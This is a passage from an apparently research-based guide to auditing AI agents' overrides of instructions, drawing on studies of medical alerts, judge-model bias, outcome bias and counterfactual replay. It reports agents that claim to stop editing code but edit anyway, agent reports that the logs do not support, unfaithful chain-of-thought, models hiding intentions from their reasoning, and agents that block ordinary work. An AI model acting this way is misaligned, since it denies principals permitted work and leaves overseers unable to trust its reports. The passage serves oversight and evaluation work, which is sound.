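The language model behind the check had detected many such faults. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming the order. But the scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the model filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The software that passed or failed each conversation did not use these scores. An auditor who wants a model to find overrides therefore has to give it a category for them and test the whole process,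 from the trace to the final count. Zhang, Wang and Lei also found that the check was worst at faults visible only by comparing several turns of a conversation. Many overrides are like this, because the agent may break an instruction long after receiving it.

Judges may also favour models related to themselves. In AuthorizationBench, Claude Opus 5.5 judged four models, one of which was Claude Sonnet 5. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores even after the researchers controlled for quality. GPT and Claude judges also tended to score other models in their families higher. But two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower.

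A judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better, so that preference alone does not show bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the same answers did better with a judge from their own family than with other judges, using four families of open models and 9,312 judgements. Answers from the Qwen family won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

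Familiarity may explain part of the preference. A judge finds text from its own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that it is the cause. If the style of the text triggers the preference, hiding the name of the model that wrote it should not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked them, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias.

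These experiments tested which answer a judge prefers, not whether it excuses an agent's override. A judge has less room for favouritism when it only has to decide whether an agent posted a reply in a forum, as in AuthorizationBench. Claude Sonnet 5 did not do especially well there. Under benign pressure, it exceeded its authorisation in 25.1% of runs, the second-highest rate of the four models, though the rate might have been higher with another judge. Whether an override was warranted is more a matter of opinion, so the risk of favouritism is probably greater. An auditor can check for favouritism by having judges from at least two model families assess the same runs and having people label a sample from each agent.

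### Correcting for a judge's errors

Those human labels also make it possible to correct the judge's count, just as they do when a model labels unsound instructions. Written with specificity, the share of negative cases that the judge correctly leaves unflagged, the formula is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

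If a judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity reports unwarranted overrides in 3% of an agent's runs, the rate corrected for the judge's errors is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or about 1.1%.

The corrected figure is only as precise as the estimates of the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the judge has read 10,000 runs, and people have estimated its sensitivity from 100 runs with an unwarranted override and its specificity from 200 runs without one. The 95% interval is then 0% to about 3%. With 2,000 runs for specificity instead, it narrows to between 0.3% and 1.8%. When unwarranted overrides are rare, people should therefore mostly label runs without one. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with perhaps ten examples of each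 kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items in different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). The paper used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. It acknowledges that the method assumes the model's error rates stay the same across the whole set.

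That assumption is risky when an auditor compares two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the fraction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Dividing by a small value magnifies errors in the estimates, and the value can differ between the models being tested. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Fiedler shows that applying the judge's error rates for one model's answers to both models can make the worse model appear better.

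Favouritism could cause the same reversal in an audit. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the unwarranted overrides by an unrelated agent but only 70% of those by an agent from its own family, with 98% specificity for both. The unrelated agent makes an unwarranted override in 10% of its runs and the related agent in 12%. If the auditor corrects both results using the 90% figure, the unrelated agent's rate comes out at 10% and the related agent's at 9.3%, so the related agent looks better although it is worse. To avoid this, the auditor needs a separate set of human labels for each agent.

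If a check passes everything, as the one for the ordering agent did, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. The denominator of the correction formula is then zero, so the count can't be corrected and contains no information about the true rate.

### Cases that stay disputed

Lee and colleagues assume that people have already resolved their disagreements, so each case has a correct label to test the judge against. That assumption is often doubtful for overrides. In the example with 100 overrides, both reviewers called 2 unwarranted and they split on 8. The rate of unwarranted overrides is therefore between 2% and 10%, depending on how one counts the disputed cases. A third reviewer could settle all 8 and produce a single figure, but an auditor who published only that figure would hide how much it depended on one person.

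It also helps to report why reviewers disagreed. If they read a criterion differently, the auditor can rewrite it and have them judge the cases again. If the trace lacks a fact they need, such as whether the agent could have reached its principal, they will not find it through more discussion. If they disagree about how much an agent should defer to people, each may have applied their own standard correctly.

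When several reviewers judge the same cases, a latent-class model can estimate how often each reviewer is wrong, even if no one knows the right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It assumes that each case has a true but hidden verdict and that each reviewer makes each kind of error at their own rate. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the verdicts, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses those rates to estimate how likely each verdict is, giving more weight to accurate reviewers. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

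The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 10% of overrides are unwarranted. Two reviewers each recognise 60% of those and wrongly condemn 10% of the warranted ones, while a third recognises 95% and wrongly condemns 2%. If the first two call an override warranted and the third calls it unwarranted, the probability that it is unwarranted is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 51\%.$$

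The third reviewer is slightly more likely to be right than the other two together.

The method needs at least three reviewers, because verdicts from only two do not provide enough information to estimate each reviewer's error rate and the true rate of warranted overrides. In its basic form, it also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Two judges from the same model family, or two specialists who trained together, may make the same mistakes, and the method will then count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

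The model also cannot distinguish errors from differences in standards. If two reviewers think an agent may act alone in an emergency and a third thinks it never may, the calculation will probably treat the third as inaccurate. An auditor who knows that the reviewers hold different standards should report a separate rate for each standard.

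## Hindsight, missing context and unreliable reasons

Reviewers can apply a written standard and agree on every verdict, yet still share a bias. One common cause is knowing how the case ended.

### How the outcome changes the verdict

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care lower when the injury was permanent.

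The anaesthetists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, so written criteria might have reduced the effect, but knowing that they should ignore outcomes probably would not have. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988) on medical decisions and gambles, people rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well, even though those who were asked felt that they should ignore outcomes. Psychologists call this outcome bias. A related tendency, hindsight bias, is to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

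In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent four cases to 191 Dutch physicians. They told some, chosen at random, that the patient had done well, told others that the patient had done badly, and told the rest nothing about the outcome. The outcome affected the physicians' judgments in three of the cases, but not in a headache case with excellent care.

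| Physicians who rated the care adequate | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

As the middle column shows, knowing that the outcome was bad led physicians to condemn decent care for the abdominal pain, while knowing that it was good tripled the share who accepted poor care for the chest pain. Physicians who knew that the abdominal patient had done badly also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who weren't told the outcome.

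An auditor can't detect the problem by reading the reviewers' comments. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors who had all failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, with 6 as the pass mark. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the result.

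Reviews of real deaths have no comparison group, because every reviewer knows that the patient died. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had doctors examine the records of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but only 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". The estimate fell much further once the researchers considered how long the patients would otherwise have lived. The count of preventable deaths therefore depends heavily on how sure a reviewer has to be and what "prevented" means. The study can't show how much of any of these figures is due to hindsight.

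Reviewers' loyalties can also bias their judgments in the opposite direction. A critic writing for APSF (2001), an anaesthesia safety foundation, suspected that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that hospitals were safer than people had been told. The critic also noted that Hayward and Hofer's figure of 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

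Outcomes could distort an audit of agents in the same way. Suppose the shop owner's agent has permission to hold suspicious mailings, and it holds the newsletter with the €4 coat because the coat is €40 on the price list. If the €4 price was a typing error, the owner thanks the agent. If she had planned a sale without writing it down, she loses a day's trade. The agent had the same evidence in both cases, so it deserves the same verdict.

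If reviewers reacted as the physicians in Plaum and colleagues' study did to the abdominal pain case, 88% would approve of the first hold and 44% of the second. In a month when 10 of 100 such holds ended badly, reviewers would call about 84% of them warranted. In an unlucky month when 30 ended badly, the figure would drop to 75%, even though the agent had done nothing differently. An auditor who reviewed only the holds that led to complaints would report that 44% were warranted. These percentages come from reviews of doctors, so they illustrate the possible distortion rather than predict it.

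### Freezing the record

PSNet recommends keeping the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the process of care. With an agent, the auditor can do this by cutting the trace at the moment the agent chose to override. The auditor has to remove everything later, including the results of the action, the principal's complaints, the agent's apology and any label such as "data loss incident". Reviewers also have to see the files as they were at the time, because a price list that someone corrected the next day would reveal the right answer. If every case came from the complaints inbox, reviewers would guess that each one ended badly, so the auditor should include uneventful cases too.

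A long override contains several decisions. An agent that deletes 400 database entries in batches of 50 sees the result of each batch before it starts the next. If the first batch produces an error message, reviewers should not see it when judging the first decision, but they should when judging the second, because the agent had seen it by then. The auditor therefore has to freeze the record separately for each decision.

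A language model reviewer that is told to disregard the outcome may still judge differently from one that never saw it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to estimate how likely an event was in each of 90 everyday situations. The models either did not know whether the event had happened, or were told that it had and that they should judge from the situation alone. In four configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models that knew the event had happened gave it a lower probability, which is the opposite of human hindsight bias. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher. The cause of these differences is unclear.

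An instruction of this kind also fell short in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). Eleven models wrote a lesson for future runs after reading about an agent that sensibly chose the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool, with access to the lesson and the full reliability record. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Telling the models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% rate to 7.5%. Deleting the outcome from the record is simpler and can't fail in this way.

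### When the outcome is evidence

Hiding the outcome has a cost, because a result can reveal something about the decision that the record leaves open. Suppose the log doesn't show whether the newsletter agent looked for notices of a sale before it held the email. Reviewers think it equally likely that it looked and that it did not. Holds go wrong 10% of the time when the agent has looked and 50% of the time when it hasn't. After one bad outcome, the probability that it did not look is

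$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 83\%.$$

If the log shows that the agent searched the right folder and found nothing, reviewers learn nothing more about whether it looked from a bad outcome. Outcomes are therefore most informative where the record is poorest, and keeping a fuller record means that reviewers lose less information when outcomes are hidden from them.

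Nakayashiki's experiment includes a similar contrast. When the reliability record included a statement that failures were independent accidents, the lesson from a chance failure raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points. Without that statement, the increase was about 18 points, but a recent failure might then have meant that the tool was currently broken, so avoiding it was not clearly a mistake.

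An auditor can keep most of this information by asking for two verdicts. Reviewers first judge the frozen record. They then learn the outcome and may change their verdict, but only if they can point to something in the frozen record that they had overlooked. For example, if customers complained that they had been promised a clearance sale, a reviewer might go back and find the notice in a folder that the agent could have searched. The auditor publishes both sets of verdicts so readers can see how many changed and in which direction. Counting the harm that overrides cause is a separate task that does require the outcomes.

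### What the record leaves out

A chart reviewer sees only what someone wrote down. Rehr and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* that they could not interview prescribers at the time of the override and may have missed things the prescribers considered. For example, a patient may have told the doctor that an earlier dose caused no trouble. In the study by Slight and colleagues, some patients whose charts lacked the promised monitoring may have been tested at another clinic.

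Information missing from a medical chart is often something the doctor knew. An agent's knowledge of a particular job, by contrast, comes from its input, which the software can save in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the software also logs each action as it happens, so the agent doesn't write that part of the record.

Reviewers have to read the log rather than the agent's summary of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final message mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only this message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

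Even a complete log omits what the principal knew but never typed. Software teams often keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents and then forget about it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed since they were added. They built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention, such as reporting progress with Python's print command, while all the existing code used another. Two agents added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file.

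An auditor reading those traces would see that the agent obeyed an instruction. Only the team could say that the rule was obsolete and the agent should have questioned it, which would make the case a possible missed override. The agent's messages might not prompt the auditor to ask the team about the rule. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but Codex CLI did so in only 2 of 80.

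The remedy is to ask the principal soon afterwards, while she still remembers what she wanted. Ideally she answers before she learns what the agent did, but she cannot do so after a visible failure. She then has a stake in whether the override is judged warranted, and may remember a warning she never gave or forget a permission that turned out badly.

Asking narrow factual questions leaves less room for this than asking whether the agent should have waited. The auditor can ask the shop owner whether she had planned a sale, when she decided on it and whom she told. The auditor can then check her answers against her calendar and her messages to staff. If nothing confirms an answer that affects the verdict, the auditor can report the verdict with and without that answer.

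Her answers will often change what needs fixing more than whether the override was warranted. If she had planned the sale but told only her sister, the price was right, but the agent could not have known that from its files. Holding the email can still be warranted, and the fix is to record sales where the agent can find them. Her answers also show whether a short message to her would have settled the matter. If she was at her desk with her phone on, holding the email without asking her is harder to justify.

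### Doctors' override reasons

Hospitals collect override reasons partly to find bad alerts. Rehr and colleagues tested whether the reason "Inaccurate warning" identifies such alerts. They gathered 26,501 overrides from six intensive care units at one US hospital between June and November 2016. Prescribers could give no reason or choose one from a list, but they could not add a comment to a listed reason. Prescribers chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 overrides (1.0%). Two reviewers then judged the 93 of these that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions.

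| Alert type | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

Some of the alerts overridden for this reason were faulty. One had matched a heparin allergy to an order for potassium chloride because both products contained salt water. But in all 15 interaction cases the warning was accurate and described a risk to the patient. Most involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and Rehr and colleagues suggest that doctors may have trusted the close monitoring in intensive care to catch any problem. If so, "will monitor", another reason on the list, would have described their thinking better.

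None of the 15 overrides were judged appropriate, but with so few cases, the true share could be as high as about one in five. The criteria also included whether the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely, and few interaction alerts would count as inaccurate by that test. The study did not review overrides with other reasons, so it can't show that "Inaccurate warning" identifies bad alerts better than "patient tolerated before" would. Since only 22 of 493 prescribers ever chose "Inaccurate warning", a hospital that relied on that reason would miss most of its unhelpful alerts.

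### Agents' explanations

An agent can explain itself at far greater length than a doctor picking a reason from a list. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that precedes the answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can persuade people even when it does not reflect how the model reached its decision.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by placing hints in the questions and checking whether models that relied on a hint mentioned it. The rate was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result among extensive evidence of the same kind. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced the computation inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model had started from an answer it was given and made up plausible steps to support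 it.

Some of this reasoning may still be useful despite these results. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews ways of testing it, concludes that its accuracy depends on the model and the task. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows the user. But auditors may not have that internal reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and half of those passages were about 40 characters or shorter.

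An agent's statement can also contradict what it does in the same turn. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked coding agents ten times in a row to keep refactoring a program (tidying its structure without changing what it does). The study tested five models on 60 small Java programs that were already in good condition, for a total of 3,000 turns. Sometimes the agent said that the code needed no further changes, or that it would not make any, and edited the code anyway. On student coursework, Claude Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns in which it made such a statement. On standard algorithms, the rate was 24.3% for Opus 4.8, 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.0% for GPT-5.5.

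The agents in this study complied with the user while appearing to refuse, so an auditor who classified the turns by what the agent wrote would record refusals that never happened.

The exact rates are uncertain because Jiang and colleagues found the statements with a keyword search. They tuned the search on turns in which the agent had changed nothing, and 72% of the turns it flagged were of that kind. The other 28%, about 167 turns, contained both stopping language and an edit. These turns count both as errors of the search and as contradictions by the agent. Some are surely real contradictions, but others may be messages such as "the code is already clean apart from one method", followed by a change to that method. Someone would have to read the turns to tell them apart.

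An AI judge may accept an agent's account of its work too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' reports by hand and found that the log did not support 63 of them. The model they had used as a judge had accepted 37 of those 63, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Because they chose the claims to cover each kind of verdict, 63 out of 99 is not the rate at which agents make false claims.

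Auditors can test a stated reason by changing what it refers to. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a version in which researchers alter the factors the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the newsletter agent writes that it held the email because the price list shows €40. The auditor reruns it from the saved point 20 times with the original list and 20 times with a list that shows €4. If the agent holds the email 18 times with the €40 list and twice with the €4 list, the price list affected its decision. If it still holds the email 17 times with the €4 list, the decision depended on something else.

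Xu and Wu tested such a change by adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation when the two disagree. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This is good evidence that the agents had followed the outdated file because it reached them as an instruction, and it doesn't rely on the agents' explanations. However, if an agent had two reasons for an override, each sufficient on its own, removing one of them in a rerun will change nothing, even if the agent reported that reason truthfully.

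### Which evidence comes first

Reviewers should first judge an override by what the agent did and what information it had, and only then consider the reason it gave. The auditor can leave the agent's explanations and the outcome out of the first reading. A good reason doesn't justify an override that the available evidence did not support. If the newsletter agent writes that it checked for a sale but the log contains no search, reviewers should treat it as not having checked.

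A bad stated reason doesn't make an override unwarranted either. If the price list clearly pointed to an error but the agent wrote that it held the email because Tuesdays are unlucky, the evidence still supported the hold. The auditor should record the reason separately and rerun the agent with a correct price, because an agent that really was avoiding Tuesdays would hold that email too.

Reasons that the agent wrote before it acted deserve more weight than later ones, including admissions it makes when challenged. Reasons can also provide leads. For example, a remark about a sale can show the reviewer which folder to open. But an auditor who penalised agents for giving bad reasons might only teach them to write better ones. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites an experiment in which models under strong optimisation pressure learned to keep their intentions out of their written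 reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

An agent's messages to its principal are different, because sending them is one of the agent's actions. A user who is told that the code needs no more changes may not look at the edits that came with the message. Reviewers should compare such a message with the log and count a false one against the agent under the disclosure criterion, whatever they decide about the edits.

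## Measuring what overrides cause

An override that reviewers judge unwarranted may not have hurt anyone. Two hospital studies tested whether overrides judged unwarranted were also more dangerous than those judged warranted.

### Harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston followed patients in six intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overridden alerts against written criteria and found 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers who did not see those judgments then looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from the use of a drug. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, about six times the rate of 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

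The direction of the effect is expected, but its size is doubtful. The study counted a total of 56 events among the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug. That total fits the two rates only if patients received the drug after about 80 of the roughly 450 inappropriate overrides, compared with more than three-quarters of the appropriate ones. The published 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 4.63 to 7.71, is also narrower than 56 events would normally allow.

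The definitions of an inappropriate override and an adverse event also overlap. Most of the alerts concerned drug combinations that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram. The pharmacists considered the patient's interval before treatment when they judged an override, and the study counted a later interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, even without symptoms. An override for a patient who starts close to 500 is therefore more likely to be judged inappropriate and more likely to be followed by an adverse event. In the one life-threatening case, the interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, but that doesn't remove the overlap.

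The other study covered high-priority drug-interaction alerts at an academic health centre from April 2016 to March 2017. Clinicians overrode 95.7% of the 16,011 alerts. Researchers reviewed all 193 overrides of the highest-severity alerts and a random sample of 371 of the other overrides. They judged 68.7% of the random sample appropriate, but only one of the 193. Patients received the drugs after 423 of the reviewed overrides. Adverse events followed 9.4% of the 212 inappropriate overrides in this group (about 20 events) and 4.3% of the 211 appropriate ones (about 9).

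This twofold difference could come from the drugs rather than the decisions. Of the 308 inappropriate overrides, 192 involved the most dangerous drug pairs. A fairer test would compare appropriate and inappropriate overrides of the same alert, but the most dangerous group had only one appropriate override, so there is almost nothing to compare. An auditor of agents has the same problem and should compare payments with payments and deletions with deletions, to avoid mistaking the danger of the task for a fault in the agent's judgement.

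Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that reviewers' verdicts are related to harm, but the relationship is loose. In the interaction study, more than 90% of the inappropriate overrides that reached a patient led to no detected event, so a count of unwarranted overrides is a poor substitute for a count of injuries.

### The missing comparison

When a doctor overrides an alert, the order goes ahead, and any harm the alert predicted can show up in the patient's chart. But an agent's override usually stops the instructed action. If the shop owner's agent holds back a newsletter, nobody learns how customers would have reacted to it.

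Let $Y_i(0)$ be the harm that occurs if the agent follows instruction $i$, and $Y_i(1)$ the harm that occurs if it overrides it. The override prevents $Y_i(0) - Y_i(1)$, but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The average benefit of an agent's overrides is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid \text{overridden}] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid \text{overridden}],$$

and the log has no data for the first term. The harm rate among the instructions that the agent followed can't fill the gap, because the agent chose which ones to follow.

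This gap flatters an agent that blocks a lot. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 instructions, of which 20 would cause an incident.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions blocked | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless instructions blocked | 5 | 285 |
| Incidents that people see | 5 | 5 |
| "Incidents prevented", counting every block | 20 | 300 |
| Incidents actually prevented | 15 | 15 |

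Agent D prevented no more harm than Agent C and stopped 285 pieces of ordinary work, but a dashboard that counts every block as a prevented incident would make it look fifteen times as useful. Counting only visible incidents is no more reliable, because an agent that blocked half of all instructions at random would cut incidents from 20 to about 10.

### The hard-stop trial

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison because it randomly assigns who faces the override. The closest medical precedent for a machine overriding a human is a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding. Strom and Schinnar's team published the results in 2010, and the two describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

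The usual safeguard was for a pharmacist to phone any clinician who prescribed both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together. The new alert blocked the order and stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". A clinician could get past it only by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the pneumonia exemption for only seven alerts. The team called the design a "nearly" hard stop because it allowed these two exceptions.

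The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hard stop or to the usual phone calls, according to the trial report. Strom and Schinnar's later account gives 1,971. From August 2006 to February 2007, the software blocked 194 orders in the hard-stop group. In the control group, it recorded 148 orders it would have blocked but showed the clinicians nothing.

The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of the 194 blocks (57.2%) and after 20 of the 148 hidden alerts (13.5%). The share of alerts followed by a reorder was therefore about half as large in the hard-stop group, at 42.8% compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar write that the hard-stop group was 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds.

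The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because the hard stop seemed so certain to work that the control group would be missing out. The board eventually approved the trial with monthly monitoring, then ended it early because of four patients in the hard-stop group. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

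Accounts differ on whether these delays injured anyone. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". Penn Medicine, the university's health system, wrote that the delays harmed none of the four patients, and the team found no infection or clotting event in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. The documented harm is therefore the danger patients faced while they went without treatment they needed.

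The hard stop succeeded on the trial's chosen measure even though it delayed treatment, partly because the team counted only whether the clinician reordered the drug. A clinician who gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed was therefore counted as having made the desired response. A developer would make the same mistake by scoring an agent's override as a success whenever the user doesn't repeat the instruction.

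The trial didn't establish the benefit of the hard stop either. Strom and Schinnar say that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to learn how much bleeding the combination caused. The search for harm was also one-sided, because it covered delays likely or definitely due to the hard stop, and patients whose clinicians never saw the hard stop could hardly have such a delay. So the trial shows a large change in behaviour and four serious delays, but not whether patients were better or worse off overall.

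The hospitals dropped the hard stop and pharmacists went back to calling, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes with good reason.

### What other studies of alerts measure

Few studies of alerts measure more than what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Only 10 or 11 (the paper gives both numbers) reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. The review lists the Philadelphia trial as a success on prescribing, but not on patient outcomes.

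The evidence on hard stops has the same weakness. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports on a review of 32 articles about them by researchers at Yale. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which a user can pass by entering a reason. Hard stops worked better in three of the four, but no study compared adverse event rates.

Users also found ways around hard stops. In one study, staff avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained a hard stop. In another, researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered one. People whose agent often overrides them may do something similar, such as describing a customer list as test data. An auditor would then see fewer overrides, but the record of what people had asked for would be less accurate.

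### Defibrillators that wait

An implanted defibrillator automatically delivers a shock or a burst of rapid pacing when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. In MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, researchers randomly assigned patients to conventional settings or to one of two more cautious ones. With one, the device treated only the fastest rhythms, and with the other, it waited longer before acting. A committee classified the devices' actions as appropriate or inappropriate.

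Both cautious settings greatly reduced inappropriate treatment. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) report in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* that deaths from any cause were also 55% lower with the setting that ignored slower rhythms than with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.45).

Appropriate treatment also became less common, and patients did no worse without it. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop on their own. A committee could therefore correctly find that a device had identified such a rhythm, even though the patient would have recovered without treatment. An agent can likewise block an unsound instruction that the owner would have noticed and withdrawn ten minutes later.

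The College called the trial's results hypothesis-generating. A later trial, ADVANCE III, supports the safety of waiting. Devices that waited longer delivered 37% fewer treatments without putting patients at greater risk.

A wearable defibrillator warns before it delivers a shock, and a conscious patient can press a button to hold the shock back. In a European registry of 781 patients, which De Sensi and colleagues discuss, 22 patients held back 47 shocks. Recordings showed that 24 of these episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm the device is supposed to treat. The device shocked patients for only 13 episodes in the whole registry. The patients who pressed the button are not a fair sample, since anyone who had fainted could not have pressed it, but counting every appropriate shock as a life saved would still exaggerate the benefit.

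An evaluation also has to measure harms other than the one an override is meant to prevent. In a trial of 674 people who had recently had a heart attack, 12 patients with an implanted defibrillator died of an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 29 without one. Yet the overall death rate was almost the same in both groups, because more patients with the device died of other causes. Similarly, an agent that blocks risky database changes might reduce data loss but lead staff to make the same changes by hand and introduce different errors.

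### Rerunning the situation in a sandbox

To estimate an override's effects, auditors can restore a copy of the working environment to the moment before the override and run it forward in two branches, one with the override and one with the agent following the instruction. The agent's later choices vary from run to run, so each branch needs many repetitions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the result of an intervention as a distribution of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

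Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this idea. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, cancelling orders and adjusting stock. The software restores the exact state before step $t$, replaces the agent's action $a_t$ with another action $a'$, and lets the same agent continue. If $S(a)$ is the share of continuations that succeed after action $a$, the estimated effect of the replacement is

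$$S(a') - S(a_t).$$

The subtracted term is a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action after the same restart. Without it, the new action would get credit for every run in which the agent would have recovered anyway. Canale and Soulis use five continuations for each term.

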